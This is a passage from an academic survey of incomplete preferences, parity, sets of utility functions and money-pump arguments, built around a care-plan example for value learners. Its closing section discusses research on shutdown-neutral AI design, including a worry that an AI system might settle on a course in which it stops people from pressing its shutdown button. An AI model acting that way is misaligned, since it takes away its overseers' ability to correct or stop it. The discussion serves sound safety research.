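- x and y are on a par if some permissible ranking places x above y and another places y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves a gap between them.

If each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one permissible ranking and there are no others, A+ is better than A, while A and B are on a par. A and B would be incomparable only if the woman were required to have a gap, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Rabinowicz doubts that such requirements are common. He mentions a parent who must decide which of two children to save, but wonders whether a requirement not to prefer either child would come from morality instead of rationality. If a gap is permissible but not required, he calls the options weakly incomparable. Each permissible ranking contains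 one of four attitudes to a pair of options x and y: a preference for x, a preference for y, indifference or a gap. One or more of these attitudes can be permissible, which gives fifteen combinations, so the model allows far more relations than the usual three of better, worse and equally good.

The model's main attraction is that it uses ordinary preferences to explain parity. Chang had argued that parity shows standard decision theory is wrong about which attitudes people can have towards two options. Rabinowicz needs no new attitude, only the distinction between required and permitted preferences. He claims to show that parity is coherent, not that any options are in fact on a par.

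Gert had modelled the permissible preferences differently, giving each option an interval of permissible strengths. One option is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. But in the care example, A is worth between 5.0 and 6.0 and A+ between 5.4 and 6.6, so their intervals overlap even though A+ is better at every weight. Choosing other intervals does not solve the problem. A plan B+ that scores (3, 9) is better than B and unranked against A. Since A+ is better than A, its interval must lie entirely above A's. Since A+ is not better than B, B's interval must reach at least as high as A+'s lowest point, which is above all of A's interval. The interval for B+ must lie entirely above B's, so it would also lie entirely above A's, making B+ better than A when the two are in fact unranked. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, also argues, with a mathematical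 proof, that intervals cannot represent parity. A value learner therefore cannot represent these gaps by attaching a margin of error to each plan's score, because such margins leave out how the scores vary together.

A set of rankings can also provide the gradation that Broome wanted. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) use it to define how close one option comes to being better than, worse than or equally as good as another. In the care example, if all weights in the range count equally, A+ ranks above B on about 73% of them and A does so on 50%, so A+ comes closer than A to being better than B. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive, which Hájek and Rabinowicz compare to Condorcet's paradox of majority voting. If the permissible rankings are x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then x is above y in two of the three, y is above z in two,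 and z is above x in two.

Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this to a puzzle in population ethics, in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. They argue that some steps are only "almost better", so the last population need not be better than the first. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the model a step forward but argue that using it to avoid ranking the last population above the first has serious drawbacks.

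Broome's objection concerns cyclic preferences. It is permissible for the woman to prefer B to A+, and permissible for her to prefer A to B, but she must prefer A+ to A. Together these preferences form a cycle, so the model needs to rule out holding all three at once. Rabinowicz cannot do this by appealing to the fact that "better" has no cycles, because he defines "better" by permissible preferences. He could point out that people with cyclic preferences may trade their way to a worse outcome. Broome replies that this assumes that choices leading to such an outcome are impermissible, which is what needs explaining.

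In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz admits that his earlier model is open to objections and reinterprets preference to meet them. Preferring x to y now means favouring x more strongly than y, which makes preference cycles impossible at any one time. According to Broome, this still does not explain what is wrong with the woman's two choices, because she may have changed how strongly she favours the plans, and such a change can be rational. But the reinterpretation does ensure that "better than" is transitive, which is all a value learner needs from the model.

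### What a value learner would record

The accounts differ in what they make true of A and B and in how a value learner would have to store the result.

| Question | Incomparability | Parity | Vagueness | Permissible preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What holds between A and B? | No positive relation | A fourth relation | It is indeterminate which is better | Preferring either is permissible |
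| Is that relation transitive? | No | No | No | No |
| Is "neither is better" true? | True | True | Indeterminate | True |
| What data structure records it? | A missing entry | A fourth label | A set of sharpenings | A set of rankings |

One example shows that none of the relations is transitive. A+ is unranked against B, and B against A, but A+ is better than A. "Better than" is transitive on all four accounts, though. A learner can group equally good options and treat each group as one item, but it cannot do this with unranked options.

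Broome's vagueness account and Rabinowicz's permissible-preference account can use the same data, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Apart from borderline ties, both count a plan as better when it scores higher on every weight. They differ when A scores higher on some weights and B on others. For Broome, each weight gives a precise meaning of "better", and it is definitely true that either one plan is better or the two are equally good. For Rabinowicz, each weight gives a preference the woman is permitted to have, and it is false that either plan is better or that they are equally good. If she says she prefers A, Rabinowicz can treat this as a fact about her that leaves A and B on a par. If she says that A *is* better, her claim is false on his account and indeterminate on Broome's.

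The accounts can also be combined. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, argues that the two can coexist. He adds vagueness to a model that already contains incommensurability. It could be vague, for example, whether a weight of 0.6 is permissible. The learner would then need a separate set of permissible rankings for each sharpening of "permissible".

Incomparability and parity also share a structure, because a missing entry and a fourth label can mark the same pairs. Rabinowicz argues that even complete information about which options are better, worse or equally good does not determine which remaining pairs are on a par. A learner would also need to know whether opposing preferences are permissible. Erik Carlson, who does not analyse value in terms of preferences, proposed in 2007 to define parity using only "better". He calls z almost better than y if z is not better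 than y but, for instance, everything better than z is also better than y. Two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other. Rabinowicz objects with a domain of three options in which z is better than x, but neither is better or worse than y. Nothing is better than z, so z trivially counts as almost better than y. Carlson's definition therefore puts x and y on a par, whereas on Rabinowicz's account they could be incomparable.

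A set of rankings or sharpenings also preserves connections between pairs, which missing entries and labels lose. For example, at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, A+ ranks above B or B ranks above A, and at some weights both are true. A learner could work this out if it stored the weights, but not if it recorded only that B is unranked relative to both A and A+.

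## Sets of utility functions

A multi-utility representation of a ranking is a set of utility functions such that one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the options are unranked. In the care example, the acceptable weights supply such a set, and the gaps in the ranking follow from it. A value learner instead infers the functions from comparisons, so it matters which partial rankings have such a set and how far a ranking determines it.

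### One function for a partial ranking

Aumann kept a single utility function u but required less of it. For all lotteries L and M:

- if L ≻ M, then E[u(L)] > E[u(M)];
- if L ~ M, then E[u(L)] = E[u(M)].

Neither condition applies to unranked lotteries, so u may order those in any way. Aumann proved that such a function exists when there are finitely many possible outcomes and the partial ranking satisfies independence and a weak form of continuity. His continuity condition says that if lotteries that come ever closer to M are all better than N, then N is not better than M. In a 1964 correction, Aumann withdrew the original statement of another result, Theorem B. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking, or if the continuity condition is stronger.

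In the care example, the function with a weight of 0.5 meets both conditions. It gives A+ a value of 6.0 and A and B 5.5 each. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that A+ is better than B and that A and B are equally good, although both pairs are unranked. The same function would fit a woman whose acceptable weights ran from 0.3 to 0.7, or one for whom 0.5 was the only acceptable weight. Dubra and colleagues say the major disadvantage of Aumann's approach is that nobody can recover the ranking from the function.

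The function is still useful because, as Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, no available option beats one that maximises it. That is enough for a system that only has to pick an acceptable plan, but not for one that has to report which other plans would also have been acceptable.

### Sets of functions for sure options

Economists replaced the single utility function with several in order to represent pairs of options that a person's preferences leave unranked. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) assigns each option a list of numbers, one from each function, and proves that a continuous assignment exists when the ranking is "not too incomplete".

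If the functions need not be continuous, every partial ranking of sure options has a multi-utility representation. For each option z, define a function u_z that gives an option x the value 1 if x ≿ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so none of these functions gives y a higher value than x. If x is not at least as good as y, then u_y gives y the value 1 and x the value 0. For the three plans A, A+ and B, the functions are as follows:

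| Function | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u_A+ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u_B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A+ does at least as well as A in every row. B does better than A in one row and worse in another, and the same is true of B compared with A+.

These functions jump between 0 and 1, so a tiny change to a plan can change its value abruptly. In 2011 Evren and Ok proved that continuous functions can replace them under mild conditions. For example, this is possible if the options form a closed region of ordinary space, like the square of plans with scores from 0 to 10, and the ranking is preserved in limits. That is, if x₁ ≿ y₁, x₂ ≿ y₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach x and y, then x ≿ y.

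A set of this kind contains no information about preferences between lotteries. If a function's values are all positive, squaring them leaves its ranking of sure options unchanged but can reverse its ranking of lotteries. A value learner that has to act under uncertainty therefore needs a theorem about lotteries.

### The theorem for lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop the idea, and Aumann wrote that he did not see how to work it out. Dubra and colleagues worked it out for lotteries over a compact metric space, such as the square of care plans. A compact metric space is a set of outcomes with a distance between any two, in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that approaches some outcome in the set. They keep the independence axiom, but assume only that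 adding a shared component to both lotteries preserves their ranking, not that removing one does. Their continuity axiom requires that if L₁ ≿ M₁, L₂ ≿ M₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach L and M, then L ≿ M.

A reflexive and transitive ranking of the lotteries satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

L ≿ M if and only if E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U.

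L is therefore better than M if its expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function in U and higher under at least one. If U contains only one function, or several that rank all lotteries the same way, the ranking is complete and the result is the classical theorem.

The proof turns the ranking into a geometric shape.

1. Subtract M from L to get a list of changes in probability. If L gives plan A for certain and M is a fair coin toss between A and B, the change is +0.5 on A and −0.5 on B.
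2. Show that only this difference matters. Independence allows a shared component N to be added to both lotteries. To see that it can also be removed, let a be the largest share for which aL + (1 − a)N ≿ aM + (1 − a)N. Two uses of independence give the same ranking for a share of 2a/(1 + a). This is larger than a unless a = 1, so a must be 1 and L ≿ M.
3. Collect the differences L − M for all pairs with L ≿ M, together with their positive multiples. They form a convex cone C, a shape that contains the sum of any two of its members. L ≿ M exactly when L − M lies in C.
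4. Use continuity to show that C includes its own boundary. This is the hardest step, and the one that needs the set of outcomes to be compact.
5. Suppose that L is not at least as good as M, so that L − M lies outside C. The separating-hyperplane theorem then supplies a flat surface through the origin with C on one side and L − M strictly on the other.
6. That surface corresponds to a utility function v. It gives L a lower expectation than M, but never contradicts a ranking in C. The set of all functions that respect C therefore represents the ranking.

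In the care example, value is linear in the two scores, so a lottery over plans matters only through its expected scores, and the cone C is a region in the plane of score changes. With weights on independence from 0.4 to 0.6, a change belongs to C if it does not lower value at either end of the range. A loss of one point on either score then needs a gain of at least 1.5 points on the other. Moving from B to A+ gains 6 points of independence and loses 5 of safety, a ratio of only 1.2, so A+ is not at least as good as B, and the function with a weight of 0.4 ranks B higher. The reverse move has an even lower ratio, and the function with a weight of 0.6 ranks A+ higher. Moving from A to A+ gains a point and loses nothing, so it lies in C.

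*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) assumes only independence and derives a more general kind of expected-utility representation for any reflexive ranking of lotteries. Adding continuity, transitivity and completeness one by one sharpens the representation, which shows what each axiom contributes.

### In what sense the set is unique

A single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets of utility functions, U and V, represent the same ranking exactly when they generate the same closed cone. The cone generated by a set contains every function formed by multiplying members of the set by non-negative numbers, adding the results together and adding any constant, as well as the limits of such functions.

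The two functions with weights 0.4 and 0.6 therefore represent the same ranking as the whole range between them. The function for 0.5, for example, is the average of the two, so it ranks any two options the same way whenever they both do. A woman torn between exactly two views of independence would rank all plans, and all lotteries over plans, the same way as a woman who accepts every weight in the range. A learner could not distinguish the two women from their comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect answers.

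The same holds for any measure that counts functions. For example, A+ ranks above B on 73% of the acceptable weights, but on 50% if the set contains only the two end weights. The ranking is consistent with both sets, so a learner that reports such a percentage needs other grounds for its choice of set and for the importance it gives each function.

Each function also has its own zero point and unit. Doubling every value of the function for 0.4 while leaving the one for 0.6 alone changes no ranking but changes the average of the two functions. Dubra and colleagues use weighted sums of this kind to show that, under their axioms, a single continuous function of Aumann's type always exists. Many such sums usually exist, and the ranking provides no basis for choosing among them.

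### When continuity forces completeness

If completeness is not assumed, the textbook versions of continuity are no longer equivalent, and the choice between them can determine whether a ranking can leave any two options incomparable.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom stated earlier concerns limits along a line of mixtures. It is weaker than the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues, who left open whether a weaker condition would be enough for a multi-utility representation. Shapley and Baucells showed in 1998 that this axiom is enough when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In that case, the rankings that satisfy the three axioms other than completeness are exactly those with a multi-utility representation.

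With infinitely many outcomes, this can fail. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) proved that it fails for some ranking whenever the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. Their counterexample is a cone that contains the endpoints of every line segment whose other points lie in it, but no flat surface can separate the cone from certain points outside it. They also showed that an additional condition, countable domination, rules out such cases. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the gap in value within any ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of the gap within some pair on the list. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and McCarthy and colleagues know of no useful condition that is both.

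Strengthening continuity causes a different problem. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that two conditions which look harmless separately can together exclude gaps. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) state his theorem for a transitive and reflexive ranking of a connected space, meaning one that does not divide into two separate open parts. Suppose that at least one option is better than another, and that for every option z:

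- the options at least as good as z, and those that z is at least as good as, each form a closed set, which includes its boundary;
- the options better than z, and those worse than z, each form an open set, which includes none of its boundary.

Then the ranking is complete.

The edge of a gap shows why. Plan B ranks above a plan that scores (8, s) when the safety score s is below 0.5, and the two are unranked when s is just above 0.5. At s = 0.5, the condition on closed sets requires B to be at least as good as the plan, because B is at least as good as every plan with s just below 0.5. The condition on open sets prevents B from being better, because some plans with s just above 0.5 are not worse than B. The two would therefore have to be equally good at s = 0.5, but then a plan with s = 0.6 would be better than B, although the two are unranked. A ranking with a single weight of 0.5 avoids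 this problem because B and the plan tie at s = 3, which forms the boundary between "worse" and "better".

The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that gaps are irrational. Its two conditions together rule out every possible verdict at the edge of a gap, and anyone who believes in gaps can reject one of the conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a short list of separate plans, which is not a connected space, though it does apply to the lotteries over such a list, which are connected. Juan Dubra proved a version for lotteries. Given transitivity, independence and at least one strict preference, any two of completeness, continuity along mixtures and the Archimedean axiom imply the third. The Archimedean axiom is that if lottery L is better than lottery M, then L remains better after mixing in a small enough chance of any other lottery.

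Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok keep the closed sets. Evren keeps the open ones, and obtains a compact set U in which

L ≻ M if and only if E[u(L)] > E[u(M)] for every u in U.

Two lotteries are equally good if every function gives them the same expectation. All other pairs are unranked. The two theorems disagree only about boundary cases. For example, the plan that scores (8, 0.5) ties with B only at a weight of 0.6. B is better under Dubra and colleagues' rule, but the two are unranked under Evren's.

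Evren's motive is practical. A system that maximises the function for 0.6 might choose the plan that scores (8, 0.5) over B, although B is better under the rule of Dubra and colleagues. Under Evren's rule, maximising any function in the set selects an option that no available option beats. If the available lotteries include all their mixtures and U is convex, every unbeaten lottery also maximises some function in U. Evren accepts a drawback of his rule, which is that one option may not count as better than another even when some functions favour it and none favour the other.

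### Uncertainty about the world

In all these theorems the probabilities are given and the gaps come from what the person values. Truman Bewley's theory of 1986 reverses this: the person has one utility function u but a set Π of probability distributions over states of the world. An act f, which has a possible consequence in each state, is better than an act g if and only if

Σ π(s)u(f(s)) > Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every π in Π,

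where π(s) is the probability of state s. The sum runs over all the states.

Suppose that 0.5 is the only acceptable weight in the care example. Plan A's safety score is 5 if the visiting helpers prove reliable and 1 if they do not, so plan A is worth 6.5 or 4.5, while plan B is worth 5.5. If every probability of reliable helpers from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, plan A's expected value ranges from 5.3 to 5.7. This range includes values above and below 5.5, so the plans are unranked even though the woman's values are complete.

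Gaps in beliefs and gaps in values can occur together. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and later Galaabaatar and Karni, represented the resulting preferences with a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. One act is better than another if it has higher expected utility under every pair. The pairs also show which beliefs go with which values. Suppose the woman's daughter gives independence a weight of 0.4 and puts the probability of reliable helpers at 0.6, while her son uses a weight of 0.6 and a probability of 0.4. Plan A is worth 5.24 to the daughter and 5.84 to the son, so both rank it above a plan that scores (5, 5). A learner that stored weights and probabilities separately would also have to consider a weight of 0.4 with a probability of 0.4. That combination gives A a value of only 4.76, so the learner could no longer conclude that A is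 better.

Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness from the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, which concern acts that yield a lottery in each state. The remaining axioms give a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, in which the value of a consequence can vary with the state. At least one member of the set must be a pair of a probability distribution and a utility function, but the others need not be, so dropping completeness does not by itself produce a set of such pairs.

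The members of the set that are not pairs of one belief and one set of values come from averaging. Any ranking the daughter and son share also holds for the average of their two expected utilities. In that average, the weight on independence is 0.48 if the helpers are reliable and 0.52 if they are not, so the average cannot be separated into one belief and one set of values. Nau needs a stronger axiom of state-independence to exclude such averages and obtain only pairs.

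A learner can also estimate the value of whole acts from a person's choices without assuming that this value separates into beliefs and tastes, as in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). This requires fewer assumptions, but a learner that doesn't separate beliefs from tastes cannot tell whether more information about the helpers would settle the choice.

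### From one weight to all weights

Widening the range of acceptable weights can leave fewer pairs of plans that all the functions rank the same way. With a single weight, the ranking is complete. If every weight from 0 to 1 is acceptable, one plan is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both independence and safety, a condition called Pareto dominance. The following table adds the badly run residential home, which scores (3, 4).

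| Pair | Weight 0.5 only | Weights 0.4 to 0.6 | All weights 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ is better | A+ is better | A+ is better |
| A and B | Equally good | Unranked | Unranked |
| A+ and B | A+ is better | Unranked | Unranked |
| A and the badly run home | A is better | A is better | Unranked |

Pareto dominance cannot rank A above the badly run home, because the home is one point safer and its five-point loss of independence doesn't count when independence has a weight of 0. Narrowing the range of acceptable weights leaves far fewer plans unranked. If plans are spread evenly over the square of possible scores, half of them are unranked against a plan that scores (5, 5) when all weights are acceptable, compared with one in six when only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are.

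First-order stochastic dominance is a similar limiting case for lotteries over money. One lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never decreases as money increases. Because this criterion assumes almost nothing about a person's attitude to risk, it leaves most pairs of lotteries unranked. A learner that reports only dominance makes few unsupported rankings but discards its information about how the person trades one value against another.

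Dominance can also describe the narrower range of weights, using different scores. Each plan's two scores are its values at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which gives (5.0, 6.0) for A, (6.0, 5.0) for B and (5.4, 6.6) for A+. One plan is at least as good as another exactly when it does at least as well on both scores. This matters for methods like the one Drago and colleagues propose, in which a learner infers several scores for each option and ranks options by dominance. The learner may fit a person's answers perfectly with scores that represent two ways of balancing independence and safety, rather than independence and safety themselves.

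### How many functions are needed

For finitely many sure options, the smallest possible number of utility functions equals the order dimension of the partial ranking, which Dushnik and Miller introduced in 1941. The order dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings such that one option is above another in the partial ranking exactly when it is above it in all the complete ones. The partial ranking of the plans A, A+ and B has order dimension 2. One complete ranking can be A+, A, B and the other B, A+, A. A+ is above A in both, while B is below the other two plans in the first and above them in the second.

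Some rankings need more utility functions. Suppose that care plans can offer independence, safety and company, and that one plan is better than another only if it offers everything the other does and more. Three plans offer just one of these things, and three offer two. The plan with only company is unranked against the plan with independence and safety, so some function has to place the company-only plan higher. The same is true of the plan with only safety and the plan with only independence, each compared with the plan that offers the other two things.

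No single function can reverse two of these pairs. Suppose one placed "only company" above "all but company" and "only safety" above "all but safety". "All but company" includes safety, so it must be above "only safety", and "all but safety" must likewise be above "only company". The four options would then form a circle. Each function can therefore reverse only one of the three pairs, so the ranking needs three functions. By the same argument, a ranking with n features needs n functions.

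Finding the smallest set is hard in general. Drago and colleagues note that deciding whether three functions are enough is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of options grows. Checking a proposed set is easy because it only requires comparing every pair of options. Finding a large set is also easy because the functions u_z described above provide one function for each option. Evren and Ok proved that, under mild conditions, the number of functions need not exceed the size of the largest group of options that are all unranked against one another, though these functions may have jumps.

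Because the minimum number of objectives is hard to compute, Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows the number in advance. If the assumed number is too small, utility functions that respect all the person's actual rankings will also agree on some pair of options that the person's values leave unranked, and the learner will rank that pair.

Lotteries can require more functions than sure options do, because the set has to reproduce the whole cone of acceptable changes. With two scores, where more of each is better, the cone lies in a plane and has at most two edges, so two functions suffice. With three scores, the cone can be round, and then no finite set of functions is enough. Evren observes that U may be infinite even when the number of outcomes is finite.

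### What a set cannot express

Some values do not fit any set of this kind. Suppose the woman gives safety absolute priority and considers independence only to break ties. She then ranks a plan that scores (0, 3) below A, which scores (8, 3). But she prefers to A any gamble that gives the plan some chance of turning into one that scores (0, 10), because the gamble's expected safety is higher than A's. Her ranking is complete, but it violates continuity. Any utility function that favoured the gamble for every positive chance would have to value the original plan at least as highly as A, so no set of ordinary utility functions represents her ranking over lotteries. Benavoli and colleagues use utilities arranged in order of priority for such cases, so that an instruction to shut down takes precedence over an AI system's task.

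A set of utility functions also doesn't specify why its functions rank options differently. The same weights fit both Broome's vagueness account and Rabinowicz's account of parity, and the theorems connect the functions only with the relation "at least as good as", so a learner would have to store the interpretation separately. Evren adds two more interpretations, comparing his own set to the possible selves of one person, any of whom might make the choice, and the set of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition of people who follow the Pareto rule.

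A set of utility functions cannot represent some unranked pairs in a single ranking as on a par and others as incomparable. Rabinowicz could draw that distinction because the permissible rankings in his model may leave some pairs unranked. A utility function ranks every pair, so the set represents all unranked pairs the same way, with some functions ranking one option higher and some ranking the other higher.

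The differences between the utility functions in a set may not come from the person's values. Drago and colleagues, following Tsoukias and Vincke, distinguish two reasons a person might call two options incomparable: incomplete or ambiguous information, and a real conflict between objectives. Their model assumes a conflict. If a family declines to compare two care plans because nobody has told them how often the helpers visit, a learner built on that assumption will fit the refusal with functions that weigh independence and safety differently.

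## Whether rationality requires a complete ranking

A ranking with gaps can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except completeness. Such a ranking is consistent, but consistent preferences can still be irrational. The main arguments that gaps are irrational concern sequences of choices and outcomes that depend on chance.

### A swap that leaves someone worse off

The argument about successive choices starts from the case that puzzled Broome, in which the woman gives up plan A+ for B and then B for A. Suppose an adviser offers her these exchanges in turn. The two plans in each exchange are not ranked against each other, so she may accept both exchanges and end up with A, although she could have kept A+.

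Philosophers call such a set-up a money pump because the loss in the standard version is a payment. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. Each argument is meant to show that people who violate an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices they would face.

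The best-known money pumps exploit circular preferences, which give a person a reason to accept each trade. Gustafsson constructs a version in which such a person must lose even if she looks ahead. The gaps in the woman's preferences do not compel her to make any trade, so she may refuse the first exchange, or accept B and keep it. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the adviser may end up having only swapped B for A+.

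If A+ and B were equally good, the loss could not occur, because A would be worse than B and she would refuse the second exchange. Gustafsson calls a slightly worse version of an option a "souring", and he distinguishes a gap from a tie by whether it remains after some souring. Otherwise someone could relabel every tie as a gap without changing behaviour. He also assumes that if a gap remains after a souring of one option, it remains after some souring of the other. The care example always meets this condition, because two plans are unranked only if each has the higher value at some acceptable weight, and a small enough loss to either plan does not change that.

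### Gustafsson's argument against gaps

To turn a permitted loss into a compulsory one, Gustafsson first argues that the woman must refuse B at the start.

1. Accepting both exchanges is irrational, because she knowingly ends up with A when she could have kept A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. Gustafsson calls this Rational Decomposition.
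3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that can still be reached from it. This is Decision-Tree Separability. By the second exchange A+ is gone, and she has no preference between A and B, so accepting A is not irrational.
4. Accepting the first exchange is therefore irrational if she goes on to accept the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later. This is Future-Choice Independence.
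6. Accepting the first exchange is therefore irrational whatever she does later.

The general lesson is a rule of precaution for a person who can either keep an option or move to a later choice between a worse version of it and a third option. If she does not prefer the third option to the worse version, she must keep the original option.

The rule protects the woman from the first pump but exposes her to another. She again has a place on A+. This time the adviser tells her in advance about a series of up to four offers, which ends as soon as she accepts one.

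| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan that scores (8.5, 3) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A, at (8, 3) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B, at (3, 8) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | A plan that scores (3, 7.5) | She keeps A+, at (9, 3) |

She reasons backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction.

- At offer 4, the plan that scores (3, 7.5) is worth more than A+ at a weight of 0.4, by 5.7 to 5.4, and less at 0.6, by 4.8 to 6.6. She might choose either.
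- At offer 3, refusing could leave her with (3, 7.5), which is worse than B, and could not bring her anything better than B. Precaution requires her to accept B.
- At offer 2, she therefore has a choice between A and B, and might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave her with A, which is worse than (8.5, 3), and could not bring her anything better than (8.5, 3). Precaution requires her to accept.

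She ends up with the plan that scores (8.5, 3), although she would have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could run such schemes one after another until the loss was ruinous.

One more premise connects this odd situation to her preferences in general. The premise is that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. On this view, it doesn't matter that she will probably never meet such an adviser, because her rationality should not depend on luck.

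A woman who judged every offer by the same acceptable weight would avoid the loss. At a weight of 0.4 she would refuse the first two offers and take B. At 0.6 she would refuse all four and keep A+. She risks the loss only because she might judge one offer by one weight and the next by another, and under premise 3 she cannot treat that as a mistake when she makes the later choice.

Rabinowicz rejects premise 2 for a similar reason. Some acceptable ranking supports the move from A+ to B, and another supports the move from B to A, but none supports both. The sequence could then be irrational even though neither choice is. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on the sequence would be useless because it would not change what she should do at any point.

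An awkward consequence of premise 5 is that Precaution forbids the woman to move to B even if she is certain she would stay there. This guards against a loss she knows will not happen, and it rules out a plan she could have chosen outright. Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on what she believes about her later choices. If the objection is that it would be irrational for her to abandon B later, he says, it is really an objection to premise 3.

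### Remembering refused options

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that an agent can avoid these losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the woman may exchange A+ for B, but she will not take A afterwards. The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because A would have been acceptable if A+ had never been available.

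The forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability describes agents without memory, which slightly misstates the premise. Gustafsson's agents can remember A+, but he thinks the memory should not affect what they do, because an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost.

The sunk-cost objection is strong against someone with circular preferences, because she can avoid a loss by sticking to a plan only if she at some point takes an option she likes less than another available one. It is much weaker against someone with a gap in her preferences. Concern for sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to reject something better, but the woman does not prefer A to B, so she gives up nothing she prefers if she chooses between them based on her memory of A+.

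Gustafsson can still insist that his conclusion holds despite the policy. The policy guarantees that she will not lose, but premises 2 to 5 still imply that her first exchange is irrational unless it would be irrational to break the policy. The disagreement is then about whether to call her irrational, since both sides can agree that she will never end up with A. Gustafsson, writing with Francis, acknowledges that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

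Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the policy into a formal rule. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule in Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley holds that rationality does not require completeness. His rule removes every option that is worse than another available one, then every option that is exactly as good as a removed one, and so on. If the ranking is transitive, the later steps remove nothing more.

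Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole courses of action and adds a memory. Where nothing depends on chance, it amounts to the following. Let S₀ be the courses of action open at the start and S those still open now. An agent may follow a course p in S if and only if

(a) p survives Strong Maximality in S, and
(b) no course in S₀ leads to a better result than p does.

In the series of four offers, only A+ and B satisfy the rule at the start, because each of the other plans is worse than one of them. If the woman aims for A+, she refuses every offer. At offer 4, condition (a) would let her take the plan that scores (3, 7.5), but condition (b) excludes it because B was available. She can therefore refuse B at offer 3 without risking ending up with a worse version of it, so she does not need to take precautions against that outcome.

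Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never choose a course of action when a better one is available. The result holds for agents who simply pick a course and pursue it, and for those who use backward induction. It also covers choices that involve chance, though for the first kind of agent he assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on the agent's later plans. The proof shows that a person can keep the gaps in her preferences and still never choose a worse course over a better one, if she gives up separability. It does not refute Gustafsson's derivation, which assumes separability.

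Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, study the small-improvement argument and two variants. They conclude that these arguments arguably reveal a problem for rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete.

### Whether such an agent acts as if its ranking were complete

A rule that depends on past choices may, in practice, remove the gaps in an agent's preferences. Petersen calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent may choose. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the researcher John Wentworth objects that the rule only makes this process happen earlier. He argues that the agent picks a course of action at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that course.

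Petersen replies that one choice does not establish a preference. Offered A, A+ and B, the woman might take B today and A+ if she got the same offer again. If she preferred B to A+, she would never choose A+ when B was available. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked towards the water.

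The dispute has a practical origin in Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with preference gaps between outcomes in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth worries that such a system could happen to settle on a course of action in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not prevent this, and says Thornley's proposal relies on further conditions.

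Trammelling does occur when an agent fails to foresee its later options. Suppose the woman gives up A+ for B, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A. An extended version of Petersen's rule requires her to keep B because A+ was once available, so she acts as if she preferred B to A, though she does not.

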